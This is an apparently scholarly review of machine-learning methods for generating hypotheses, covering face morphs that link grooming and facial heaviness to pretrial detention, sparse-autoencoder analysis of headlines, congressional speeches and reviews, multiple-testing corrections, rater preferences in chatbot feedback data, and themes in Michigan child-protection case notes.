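Fifty-four participants each saw 50 pairs of morphs and guessed which face in each pair had the higher risk of detention. In a typical pair, the predicted probability of detention was 13% for one face and 41% for the other. At first, participants did little better than chance, as they had with real mug shots. After 30 pairs with feedback, they were right 67% of the time.

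The researchers then asked participants to describe the difference. Three research assistants who did not know the results sorted the answers into categories, and a description counted towards a category only if at least two assistants agreed. Nearly 40% of participants described how well groomed the person was. Common words included "shaved", "cleaner", "moustache" and "scruffy".

To look for a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed morphs that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. They matched each detained defendant with a released one who was equally well groomed and had a similar skin tone, which is correlated with grooming, and trained a new network on these matched cases. Because grooming did not differ between the detained and the released, it was little help in predicting detention. They could instead have trained a model to predict grooming and moved only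 in directions that left its prediction unchanged. But because grooming and detention are correlated, that model's errors would tend to push in the same direction and add up over hundreds of small steps.

Another 52 participants looked at morphs from the new network. About 22% of their comments described a heavier, wider or rounder face, and the heavier faces had the lower predicted risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the separation was imperfect, since some pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

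### The two features and real decisions

When participants name a feature they see in artificial faces, the name is only a guess about what the network uses until someone measures that feature in real photographs. The researchers had 343 new workers rate the mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and had workers rate heaviness the same way. Both ratings correlated with the network's predictions and with whether the defendants were detained. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter than for the worst-groomed, and 7 points lower for the heaviest-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced.

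Ludwig and Mullainathan note that both gaps exceed the 4.8-point gap between violent and non-violent arrests. But this compares the extremes of two continuous scales with a simple split into two groups. Per standard deviation, the detention rate falls by 2.0 points for grooming and 2.8 for heavy faces, and rises by about 2.3 for a violent charge. So the two facial features are about as closely related to detention as the type of charge, which is still surprising. Together, the two features account for only 0.6% of the variation in decisions.

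Controlling for demographics, the known facial traits and people's guesses weakens the result for grooming much more than the result for heavy faces. The coefficient for heavy faces hardly changes, from −0.023 to −0.022 per point on the scale, while the coefficient for grooming falls by half, from −0.020 to −0.010, and just misses significance at the 5% level. The controls may be too strict, since a shave can make someone look more competent, and controlling for apparent competence removes that part of its effect. But the published summary that both features predict release after these controls is much better supported for heavy faces than for grooming.

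The ratings of grooming are also noisy. Two workers' ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. Averaging the 10.8 ratings that each photograph in the main results received on average raises the reliability to

(10.8 × 0.14) ÷ (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) = 0.64

where 1 would mean no noise. Random noise weakens a correlation, so the true link between grooming and detention is probably stronger than the measured one. The low agreement also suggests that people mean different things by "well-groomed", and some of those meanings may matter to judges much more than others.

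To find out whether the features were new to people who know the courts, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. After looking at real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The sample was small and included no judges or prosecutors, and the few mentions of grooming show that this feature was not entirely unknown.

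These practitioners were much better than ordinary participants at guessing who had been detained. Across 360 forecasts, they predicted decisions about as well as the network did. Together, their guesses and the network's predictions explained a share of the variation almost exactly equal to the sum of their separate shares, so practitioners evidently notice something in a mug shot that the network does not capture. Asking practitioners to describe morphs made from a model of their own guesses might produce further hypotheses.

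### How much remains unnamed

The known features and the two new ones together explain 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. The table shows how that share grows as each feature is added.

| Features included | Variation in predictions explained |
|---|---|
| Gender | 19.5% |
| + age, race and skin tone | 20.4% |
| + attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness | 22.0% |
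| + people's paid guesses | 22.3% |
| + well-groomed | 23.6% |
| + heavy-faced | 27.3% |

Gender alone accounts for most of the 27%. The two discoveries add 5 percentage points, which is nearly twice what all the other known features add to gender but still a small part of the whole. Dell and Rambachan treat the 27% as a measure of completeness and conclude that most of what the algorithm picks up has not yet been identified.

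That conclusion is probably too pessimistic, because variation in the predictions is not the same as information about judges. A network with an R² of 3% produces predictions that vary partly for reasons unrelated to any decision, and nobody needs a name for its errors. The published regressions allow a comparison based on the decisions themselves. The network's prediction explains 3.31% of the variation in decisions, the named features explain 2.18%, and both together explain 3.87%. The overlap is

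3.31 + 2.18 − 3.87 = 1.62

or about half of what the network explains. So the names cover roughly half of the network's useful information, although they account for only about a quarter of the variation in its output. Much of that half is again gender. The other half is what further rounds of morphing might uncover, and Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two because they wanted to show that the procedure could be repeated.

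### The ink-blot problem

To address the risk that a name comes from the researcher and not from the model (the Rorschach test problem), Ludwig and Mullainathan relied on three groups of strangers. One group described the morphs, another sorted the descriptions and a third rated the photographs.

This guards well against what individual participants imagine but less well against ideas that most people share. Participants in the age check did not know what the hidden trait was, but in the main task they knew they were guessing who would go to jail. People who share the stereotype that scruffy men get locked up could agree with one another whatever the morphs looked like. If the stereotype is partly accurate, "well-groomed" would also pass the test on real photographs.

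The participants' guesses are evidence against this explanation. If they had arrived with a useful stereotype about grooming, they should have done better than 51.4% with real mug shots and not needed practice to do well with the morphs. Still, their improvement shows only that they learned something, and people can learn to pick the right face without being able to say how. A simple control would be to show another group faces morphed in random directions, with made-up feedback about which one the judge would detain. If 40% of that group also named grooming, the morphs would have contributed little to the idea.

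Even then, grooming would still be correlated with detention, and only the case for using the procedure as a source of hypotheses would be weaker. Because the procedure relies on ordinary people, it also cannot produce a concept that people do not already have, a limitation that Ludwig and Mullainathan accept.

### Morphs that change several traits at once

A generator learns which traits go together in its training photographs, so its morphs tend to change those traits together. In the age check, the faces got greyer hair as they got older, and some participants named the hair. This is harmless for age because everyone knows what grey hair indicates, but for detention nobody knows in advance which of the changes matters.

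The most obvious complication is gender, which explains a fifth of the variation in the predictions. The network predicts much higher risks for men than for women. The article describes holding traits fixed only in the second round, and those traits were grooming and skin tone. The low-risk faces in the first round may therefore have come to look more like women's, which would remove beards and moustaches. "Shaved" and "moustache" were among the most common words participants used.

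In the ratings of real photographs, grooming is linked to the network's predictions just as strongly after controlling for gender, so gender doesn't explain the link. The ratings don't show which part of grooming matters, because the research assistants combined participants' descriptions, mostly of facial hair and cleanliness, into a single category. Separate ratings for beards, hair and cleanliness would show whether a narrower hypothesis fits, such as that judges are harder on men with beards.

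The county photographs everyone from the same distance in front of a grey wall, which removes one common source of artefacts. But the photographs usually show some clothing as well as the face, and some defendants appear to be wearing jail jumpsuits, perhaps because they were already in custody when they were charged. A network could learn that people in jumpsuits stay in jail, and a jumpsuit might also lower a worker's rating of how well groomed someone looks. Repeating the analysis with everything below the chin covered would show whether clothing affects the results.

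In June 2026, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues announced that deep learning had revealed a previously undescribed slurring in one part of the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in people at higher risk of sudden cardiac death (Patient Care Online, 2026). They found it with the same morphing technique. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for their article, a referee was surprised that the morphs changed so much in a single lead, one of the several views of the heart that the test records. The researchers replied that predictive information was spread across the leads, even though the visible change was concentrated in one. With faces too, people name what is easiest to see in a morph, which may not be where most of the model's information lies.

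### From the photograph to the courtroom

Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment to see whether the two features could influence decisions. They randomly morphed artificial mug shots to look more or less well groomed, or more or less heavy-faced, and gave each a random charge and criminal record. Online participants said which of two defendants they would detain. They were harsher on defendants with worse records, which suggests they took the task seriously. They were also harsher on defendants who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced. Changing the grooming had the same effect as moving a defendant 4 percentile points along the distribution of predicted rearrest risk, and changing the heaviness was equivalent to moving them 6 points.

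Because the researchers assigned the morphs at random, the altered faces must have caused the difference in choices. But if the grooming morphs also changed skin tone or apparent age, those changes could be responsible. Having other workers rate the morphed faces for a dozen other traits would show how much each morph changed besides its target. The participants were also not judges. They had only a face and a few facts, whereas a judge may hear from the police, the lawyers and the defendant's family.

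Several other factors could explain the link between appearance and detention in the court records. Ludwig and Mullainathan had workers rate the mug shots for signs of mental illness and poverty, and used drug charges as an indicator of addiction. Both features remained correlated with detention after they controlled for these factors. For heavy faces, they also ruled out the known effect of a baby face as an explanation.

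Poverty remains the most serious alternative explanation for the link between grooming and detention, because defendants who cannot pay bail count as detained. Someone who cannot afford bail may also be unable to afford a haircut, and strangers' ratings of a photograph are a poor measure of wealth. The researchers could remove this problem by predicting the bail decision itself, such as whether the judge demanded money and how much. The circumstances of the arrest are another possible confounder. Someone arrested after a fight may look dishevelled in the mug shot, and the judge may hear about the fight, which is not recorded in the data.

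No one appears to have published a replication in another county or a detailed criticism of the results. The locked set came from the same jail and the same courts, so testing on it could not show whether a pattern was peculiar to Mecklenburg County. The researchers have posted their data, so outsiders could run several of these checks without collecting new data.

Only an experiment in real hearings could establish that appearance changes decisions, and Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest a few. Some courts hold hearings by video, so researchers could vary the screen size and test whether appearance matters less when the defendant is harder to see. Software could also alter the defendant's face at random, though they expect its legality would be unclear. A court could also choose defendants by lottery and offer them a razor and a comb before the hearing. That would be easier to defend, but people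 who feel presentable may also speak with more confidence, and the judge might be responding to that.

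## Headlines and speeches: naming the features of text

Researchers cannot easily morph texts as Ludwig and Mullainathan morphed mug shots, so those who study headlines, speeches or reviews often start by breaking the texts down into many simple features. They then look for the features that predict the outcome, and only then ask what those features mean. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this method called HypotheSAEs. Three quarters of its hypotheses predicted the outcome in held-out texts, but at least one reflects which party was in power rather than a lasting difference between the parties.

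### From a text to a short list of features

HypotheSAEs starts by turning each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. A single one of these numbers usually mixes several concepts, so it has no sensible name. To separate the concepts, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as many features of which only a few are active at once. For an embedding *e*, the network calculates

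*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*₁(*e* − *b*₀) + *b*₁))

*ê* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The first line gives every feature a score, based on a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The second line approximates the embedding from the scores that are left. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimise the squared difference between *e* and *ê*.

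The network can use only a few features per text, so it does best if each feature stands for something that recurs across texts. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists protests, economic inequality, climate change and cats among the features learned from news headlines. This stage does not use the outcome, so the network can also learn from texts with no recorded outcome.

The outcome *y* comes in when Movva and colleagues choose which features to name. They use a lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero. It looks for the weights *βⱼ* that minimise

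average of (*y* − Σ*βⱼzⱼ*)² + λ Σ|*βⱼ*|

The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on nonzero weights. A feature keeps its weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Movva and colleagues adjust λ until exactly 20 features remain. A feature missing from the list may still matter, because the lasso may have kept a nearly identical one instead.

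The language model GPT-4o then names each remaining feature. It reads ten texts where the feature is strongly active and ten where it is only weakly active, and proposes a concept that separates them, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Movva and colleagues collect three proposals per feature, have a cheaper model check 200 texts for each proposed concept, and keep the name that best matches the feature's activity.

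For the final test, the cheaper model reads the held-out texts and marks whether each named concept is present. The test uses only these marks, so a good feature with a bad name gets no credit.

### What a bad name costs

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power a name can lose. Their measure of predictive power, *S*, is the difference in average outcome from the library example, ignoring its sign, for either the feature or its name. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

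*S*(name) ≥ *S*(feature) − δ

where δ is the naming error:

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) ÷ (the smaller of P(concept absent) and P(feature inactive))

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept in which the feature is active. Recall is the share of texts with an active feature that contain the concept. A name that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

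Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 headlines. Of these, 65% attract many clicks, compared with 45% of the other 900, so the feature's predictive power is 0.20. A proposed name also fits 100 headlines, and 90 of them are among the feature's 100. Precision and recall are both 0.9, and the naming error is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11, so the name's predictive power is at least 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09. It is that low if all ten headlines the name misses attracted many clicks and none of the ten it wrongly includes did. In that case, 55% of the headlines the name fits attracted many clicks, compared with 46% of the rest.

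If the name and the feature share only 70 headlines, the naming error rises to 0.33. This is more than the feature's predictive power, so the formula no longer guarantees that the name predicts anything. The name may still predict well, but confirming that requires the held-out test.

Feature names are often slightly wrong. In one test, Movva and colleagues labelled Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether HypotheSAEs could recover the topics. Two of its names were exactly right. Its name for roads in the north-eastern United States was too narrow (New York State routes), and its name for battles since 1800 was too broad (historical battles in general). With real data, a researcher could easily take such a name literally and test the wrong claim.

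### Headlines, speeches and restaurant reviews

Movva and colleagues applied HypotheSAEs and three rival methods to headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews. The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The speeches come from the United States Congress of 2005–07, and the outcome is the speaker's party. The reviews come from Yelp and have ratings of one to five stars.

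Each method produced 20 hypotheses per collection. A hypothesis counted as significant if it predicted the outcome in held-out texts with a p-value below 0.0025 (the usual 0.05 divided by 20), after controlling for the method's other 19 hypotheses.

| Method | Headlines | Speeches | Reviews | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
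| BERTopic | 1 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 |

NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its parts. BERTopic sorts texts into topics, and HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks for hypotheses directly. If none of the 60 hypotheses were true, an average of 0.15 would pass this threshold, so chance cannot explain any of the totals. HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and $1.29 on the speeches, compared with 15 hours and about $70 for NLParam.

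Headlines that referred to being surprised, shocked or unprepared won their comparisons about 16 percentage points more often than headlines that did not. Headlines about situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment had a similar advantage. Questions to the reader lowered the win rate by 12 points, and mentions of initiatives that help a community lowered it by 16. These hypotheses are more specific than the earlier finding that negative words attract clicks and positive words put readers off.

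Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random, so the headlines caused any difference in clicks beyond chance. But editors chose the words, so a headline that mentions surprise may also be vaguer or longer than its rival. To test the effect of mentioning surprise, researchers would need pairs of headlines that are otherwise alike.

Upworthy used some headlines in several experiments, so splitting the data by experiment would have put the same headline in both the training and the held-out data. Movva and colleagues prevented this leakage by keeping identical headlines in the same split. They also removed 28,000 rows from a period in which the archive's curators had found a problem.

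The count of 45 somewhat overstates the number of separate ideas. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses about reviews concern poor service or rude staff in slightly different words. Movva and colleagues criticise HypoGeniC for hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the meal as a whole, but their own list includes similar ones about enthusiastic exclamation marks and complaints that the food was mediocre. More useful hypotheses mention food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

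A significant hypothesis can also have almost no predictive power by itself. Speeches about economic growth were only one percentage point more likely to be Republican than other speeches, but the hypothesis became significant after controlling for the other 19 hypotheses. As with the suppressors in the simulations, a researcher should look at both a hypothesis's predictive power by itself and its significance after controlling for the others.

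The speeches provide better evidence that the method can add to earlier work. An older study had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party or the other. Predictions based on counts of these phrases ranked a random Republican speech above a random Democratic one 61% of the time. In a larger run, HypotheSAEs produced 33 significant hypotheses, 28 of which remained significant after controlling for the phrases. Adding all 33 to the phrase counts raised the figure from 61% to 74%. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, and the corresponding hypothesis adds that they criticise these companies.

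### Who asks for unanimous consent

The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican speech in Movva and colleagues' list. Speeches that contained it were 30 points more likely to come from a Republican. Members of Congress use the phrase to request an exception to normal procedure, which goes through if nobody objects.

Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, found that the phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, and that its link to Republicans reverses in other sessions. Majority status is a confounder because Republicans controlled both chambers in 2005–07 and the majority party manages the daily business. Two other entries in the list, on scheduling votes and on committee hearings, probably have the same explanation.

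Some of the hypotheses about policy may also depend on who was in power. Speeches that criticised the administration's handling of the Iraq war were 45 points less likely to be Republican, but the president at the time was a Republican. Criticism of government policies in general was the best single predictor of a Democratic speech, but under a Democratic president it might well predict a Republican one.

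The held-out test could not reveal any of this, because the held-out speeches came from the same Congress. A political scientist would probably recognise the problem with unanimous consent immediately. In a less familiar collection, such as hospital notes or customer complaints, researchers might mistake an equally misleading hypothesis for a discovery.

### Comparing texts within strata

Researchers who suspect a confounder can limit the comparison to texts that match on it. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) add this step to HypotheSAEs in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. In their example from earlier research, talk of national parks predicted a speaker's party only because public land is unevenly distributed across the states.

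The researcher first divides the texts into strata, for example by topic or period. Xu and colleagues then subtract the stratum's average from each feature score and from each outcome:

*z̃* = *z* − average *z* in the stratum

*ỹ* = *y* − average *y* in the stratum

Subtracting each stratum's averages for the feature and for party means that a feature no longer predicts party merely because it is common in a stratum with many Republicans. The lasso then runs on these differences, with extra weight on texts from small strata so that large strata do not dominate.

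Stratifying the speeches helps only if the strata are well chosen. Suppose members of the majority use a phrase in 10% of their speeches and members of the minority use it in 4%, regardless of party. A collection covers four equally large Congresses, each with the same number of speeches from both parties, and Republicans have the majority in three. Republicans then use the phrase in 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5% of their speeches and Democrats in 5.5%, so it appears to be a Republican phrase. Dividing the speeches by whether the speaker belonged to the majority removes this difference, since both parties then use the phrase equally often in each stratum. Dividing them by Congress does not, because Republicans are 6 points ahead in three Congresses and 6 points behind in the fourth.

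Xu and colleagues have a second method for differences that change direction between strata. It adds the product of each feature and each stratum indicator to the lasso, so a feature can have a different weight in each stratum.

They tested both methods on summaries of bills, arranged so that the correct hypotheses were known. A language model gave each proposed hypothesis 1 if it matched the correct one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was different. When only 20% of one group's bills concerned the policy areas of interest, the ordinary lasso scored 0.39 and the version with averages removed and strata reweighted scored 0.73. When the differences reversed between two periods, the ordinary lasso scored 0.48 and the version with products scored 0.60. Removing averages did not help in this second test.

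There is much less evidence from real texts. Xu and colleagues analysed speeches from the same Congress and transcripts of mathematics lessons, and asked two experts on each subject to rate the hypotheses that only one of the methods had found. The new method's hypotheses averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those from the ordinary lasso. Each average comes from only ten ratings of five hypotheses, so a few different ratings could have removed the gap.

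For the speeches, the strata separated discussions of policy from procedural talk, but requests for unanimous consent stayed on both lists. Stratifying by majority status would not have worked either, because every Republican in that Congress belonged to the majority, which left no majority Democrats to compare them with. Only speeches from other Congresses could separate the effect of party from that of majority status. One of the two new hypotheses, that Republicans cite statistics to argue that the economy is strong, may have a similar flaw, because members of any president's party have reason to do this.

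Sengupta and colleagues' system, ExperiGen, finds possible confounders without relying on the researcher to suggest them. One language model proposes a hypothesis, and another chooses control variables and runs the statistical tests. The first model then revises the hypothesis in light of the results. For example, if longer counterarguments seem more persuasive, the system can check whether this is because they cite more evidence. Data scientists judged fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's discoveries to be false, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods.

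They also tested machine-generated hypotheses in a randomised experiment with a large consumer brand, where sign-ups through a form rose by 344%. This is stronger evidence than any held-out correlation, although a change that works for one company's form may not work elsewhere. The system can control only for confounders that the language model proposes and the data contain. With speeches from a single Congress, it could not have distinguished features linked to being Republican from those linked to being in the majority.

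### Thousands of candidates

Methods like these can produce far more hypotheses than a person would think of, and some will pass any test by chance. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that describes how two collections of texts differ with respect to a stated goal, such as comparing the side effects patients report from two drugs. Dell and Rambachan point out that only 13 of 3,296 candidate hypotheses from this system survived a correction for multiple testing.

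Without a correction, 3,296 false hypotheses would produce about 165 significant results at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it to about 0.000015. Such a strict threshold also rejects many true hypotheses with small effects, so the low number that passed does not show that the other 3,283 were false.

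HypotheSAEs needs a much milder correction because the lasso cuts the list to 20 hypotheses before the held-out test, and the correction only has to account for the hypotheses tested there.

Even after a proper correction, the best performer's score is usually too high. Suppose 20 headline features each raise the chance of winning by 3 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The features are equally good, but some estimates will be lucky. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the apparent winner will score about

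3 + 1.87 × 2 = 6.7 points

That is more than twice its true effect. A new experiment on the winner would show an effect of about 3 points, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that readers had changed.

This bias remains in held-out data if researchers use those data to choose the top feature. They can estimate that feature's effect again on a third set of texts, or use statistical methods that allow for the selection. Rare features need particular caution because their estimates are noisier. In Movva and colleagues' headline list, the feature with the largest advantage, 26 points, is a mention of photographs or images. Used alone, that feature has only a 0.51 chance of ranking a winning headline above a losing one, which suggests that few headlines have it.

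Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests every feature rather than a shortlist. The method uses an autoencoder that other researchers trained on a language model's internal activity, and records which of its roughly 10,000 features are active in each text. Because the features do not come from the texts under study, the researcher can use all of those texts for testing, and a few hundred survey responses can be enough.

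Carlson gives an example in which most discoveries from uncorrected tests are false. Suppose an experiment changes how often people mention 100 of the 10,000 concepts. Even if the tests detect all 100, testing the other 9,900 at the 5% level adds 495 false discoveries, so 495 of 595 discoveries (83%) are false.

Carlson's correction limits the probability of making *k* or more false discoveries to, say, 5%, where the researcher chooses *k*. With *k* = 1, the limit applies to making any false discovery at all. A larger *k* allows a few, so the procedure detects more true effects. A related version limits the probability that false discoveries exceed a chosen share of all discoveries. Both versions use resampling to estimate how the features vary together, so they can be less strict than corrections designed for the worst possible dependence. The guarantees hold in large samples and require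 *k* to be small.

Carlson also objects to selecting features by how well they predict, because this narrows the search and can drop a feature that has a large causal effect but explains little of the variation. But testing 10,000 features requires stronger evidence for each one than testing 20. The guarantee applies to the features but not to their names, which a language model adds afterwards, so Carlson checks each name separately on held-out texts. If a feature passes the test but its name fits badly, the researcher knows that the groups differ but not how.

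### Whether another run would find the same features

Two training runs of an autoencoder that differ only in their random starting numbers learn different features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) acknowledge this result from earlier studies in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Features can also split, so that a larger autoencoder may have several narrow features where a small one has a single feature for a broad concept. If the features depend on the starting numbers and the size of the autoencoder, the hypotheses derived from them do too.

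They reply that the variation need not be arbitrary. They assume that a language model builds each embedding from a few basic features out of a very large set. They prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder too small to represent the whole set recovers the features most common in its training texts, and a larger one recovers these and some rarer ones. Two autoencoders can therefore differ a good deal and still share the most common features.

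To test this, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, whereas pairs produced with an older method, principal component analysis, mostly shared none and at most 15%. Some broad features that disappeared in medium-sized autoencoders returned in the largest ones, as the theory predicts.

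These results make it unlikely that the features are accidents of training, but they are only partly reassuring for hypothesis generation. The comparisons varied the autoencoders' size and training texts, and did not directly measure how much the features change when only the random start differs. About 30% of the features also had no match in at least one larger autoencoder. The theory implies that rare features are the least dependable, and these may include the ones nobody has thought of.

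An unstable feature can still lead to a true hypothesis. Once a feature has a name, researchers can search the texts for that concept without the autoencoder, as Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper. They accept that autoencoders do worse than simple methods at detecting concepts researchers have already specified, but consider them well suited to finding unknown ones. Retraining the autoencoder several times would show which hypotheses recur, and would cost little at the prices above.

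### What human raters prefer in AI responses

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two responses to the same request, but they often do not know why people preferred one response to the other. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using seven collections of such choices from which they had removed requests that have an objectively correct answer.

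They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, with 32 features of which about four are active per pair. A language model named the features, and the researchers discarded names that did not match the feature's activity in new pairs. They then estimated how each feature relates to the choice:

P(A wins) = σ(α + *βz* + γ × difference in length)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The last term controls for length, because people often prefer longer responses. The table shows how much more or less often a response with the feature won, at equal length.

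| Collection | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
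| PRISM | will not give a personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The preferences conflict between datasets. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, often voted against refusals even when the alternative was toxic, while the raters in HH-RLHF preferred responses that refused unethical requests. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, but the raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM did not. Developers who combine these datasets may therefore be training a chatbot on contradictory signals.

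A dataset can reveal a preference for a feature only if the responses being compared differ in that feature. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses meant to reflect diverse values, so they differed in content, such as environmental issues. If PRISM's results show no preference for sustainability, its raters may still have cared about it.

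The features achieved 67% of a trained black-box model's improvement over guessing, which is high for such a short list. Movva and colleagues also checked the features against 5,000 comparisons in which raters had explained their choice. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features evidently capture some of the reasons people give, but the 33% rate shows that a loose match is easy to get.

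Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not cause the preferences. The two responses on LMArena usually come from different models, so if better models also use more headings and lists, part of the 19-point advantage may reflect better answers. This explanation is less likely for Community Alignment, because one model wrote all the responses. But a response that emphasises sustainability may fit the request less well, and raters may object to the poor fit rather than to the environmental content.

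The correlation matters to developers even if it is not causal, because a chatbot trained on raters' choices can learn it. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples in which raters had voted against a refusal, the score on a safety test improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. To learn what raters respond to, researchers would have to show them the same answer with and without headings, or the same travel advice with and without a paragraph on sustainability.

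## Case notes and open answers: language models as interpreters

With headlines and speeches, an autoencoder separated the features and a language model only had to name them. A language model can also read two piles of documents and describe how they differ. Baron, Dobbie and colleagues used one in this way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions in Multistage Systems*, a 2026 working paper on child protection in Michigan that Dell and Rambachan summarise in their lecture. (Rambachan is an author of both.)

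Investigators in Michigan judge a child's risk of maltreatment to decide whether their agency should open a case against the family. Baron and colleagues trained an algorithm on the structured records, the facts about each case that the agency stores in fixed fields. They found that 36% of investigators outperformed the algorithm, and that how these investigators used the structured records did not explain their advantage. Investigators also have information that the algorithm lacks, because they visit the home, interview the family, and contact teachers and doctors. They describe what they learn in case notes.

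A share of 36% is hard to interpret without allowing for luck. If every investigator were just as good as the algorithm, about half would beat it in any limited set of cases. A simple check is whether the investigators who beat the algorithm on one half of their cases also beat it on the other half. The notes also provide indirect evidence, because two groups that differed only in luck should write similar notes.

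### From case notes to five themes

Baron and colleagues trained a model on embeddings of the notes to predict whether the investigator opened a case. They then held constant what was already known, as the librarians did with overdue books, by using the structured records to predict each case's risk and sorting the cases into bins of similar risk. Within each bin, they compared high-scoring notes with low-scoring ones.

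Two families in the same bin have similar predicted risks, but not necessarily for the same reasons. One might have a newborn baby and the other several earlier reports, and their notes would differ accordingly. A theme that only restates a database field could therefore still predict the decision within a bin. To rule this out, researchers can check whether each theme predicts the decision after they control for the individual fields.

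A language model read the contrasting notes and named five themes.

| Theme | Example from a note |
|---|---|
| Corroborated harm or injury | a woman has bruises on her arms and neck |
| Absent, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse | a child denies being hurt and has no visible injuries |
| Corroboration of adequate care | both children feel safe, and the water and electricity work |
| Caregiver absence, unstable placement or abandonment | a woman has moved out of the family home |
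| Caregiver involves the child in dangerous or exploitative conduct | a woman let a child try her wine and posted the video |

On held-out notes, the five themes captured about 84% of the embedding model's improvement over guessing. As an illustration, if that model ranked a random opened case above a random unopened one 80% of the time, the themes would do so about 75% of the time. The named facial features captured much less of the signal in mug shots. The task is easier with text because the investigators have already put what they saw into words.

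The high figure may also arise because the person who writes the note makes the decision too, and may write the note partly to justify it. An investigator who intends to open a case has a reason to describe the bruises, and one who intends to close it has a reason to mention the working electricity. The themes would then predict the decision well even if they had little influence on it. Notes from the first home visit, written before the investigator had decided, would be less open to this objection. The themes also describe what is associated with opening a case, which may differ from what puts a child in danger.

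### Better investigating or fuller notes

The higher-performing investigators recorded corroboration of adequate care 10.1 percentage points more often than the others, and ambiguous or contradictory evidence 7.3 points more often. Dell and Rambachan link this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports one's first impression. A classic remedy is to make people consider the opposite, and the higher-performing investigators may be doing this without being told.

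But the notes show only what investigators wrote down, and the better investigators may just keep fuller notes. If so, they should also record more injuries and more dangerous conduct, so comparing the two groups on all five themes would partly test this explanation.

The two groups may also open cases at different rates. Suppose every investigator mentions adequate care in 80% of notes on unopened cases and 20% of notes on opened ones. Someone who opens 30% of cases will mention it in 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62% of notes, and someone who opens 45% will mention it in 53%, a gap of 9 points even though they investigate and write in the same way. A fair comparison requires investigators with similar opening rates, or separate analyses of opened and unopened cases.

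Differences between the families are a less likely explanation. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations and relied on the almost random assignment of cases to investigators. If cases in the new study were assigned the same way, the better investigators did not just get safer families.

An experiment could separate the effect of looking for evidence from the effect of writing it down. The agency would randomly divide its investigators into a search group, a writing group and a control group. Before deciding, the search group would have to look for evidence against their first impression, for instance by calling a teacher who knows the child. The writing group would investigate as usual, submit their decision, and then list any signs of adequate care they had come across. They would decide first because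 a blank field for such signs might prompt them to look for some.

If the writing group lists about as much evidence as the best investigators normally record, ordinary investigators already find this evidence but leave it out of their notes. If the group has little to add, its members probably did not look for this evidence. The search group would show whether looking for it improves decisions. The agency should judge those decisions by later maltreatment and by how many families it opens cases against, since neither measure depends on how investigators write.

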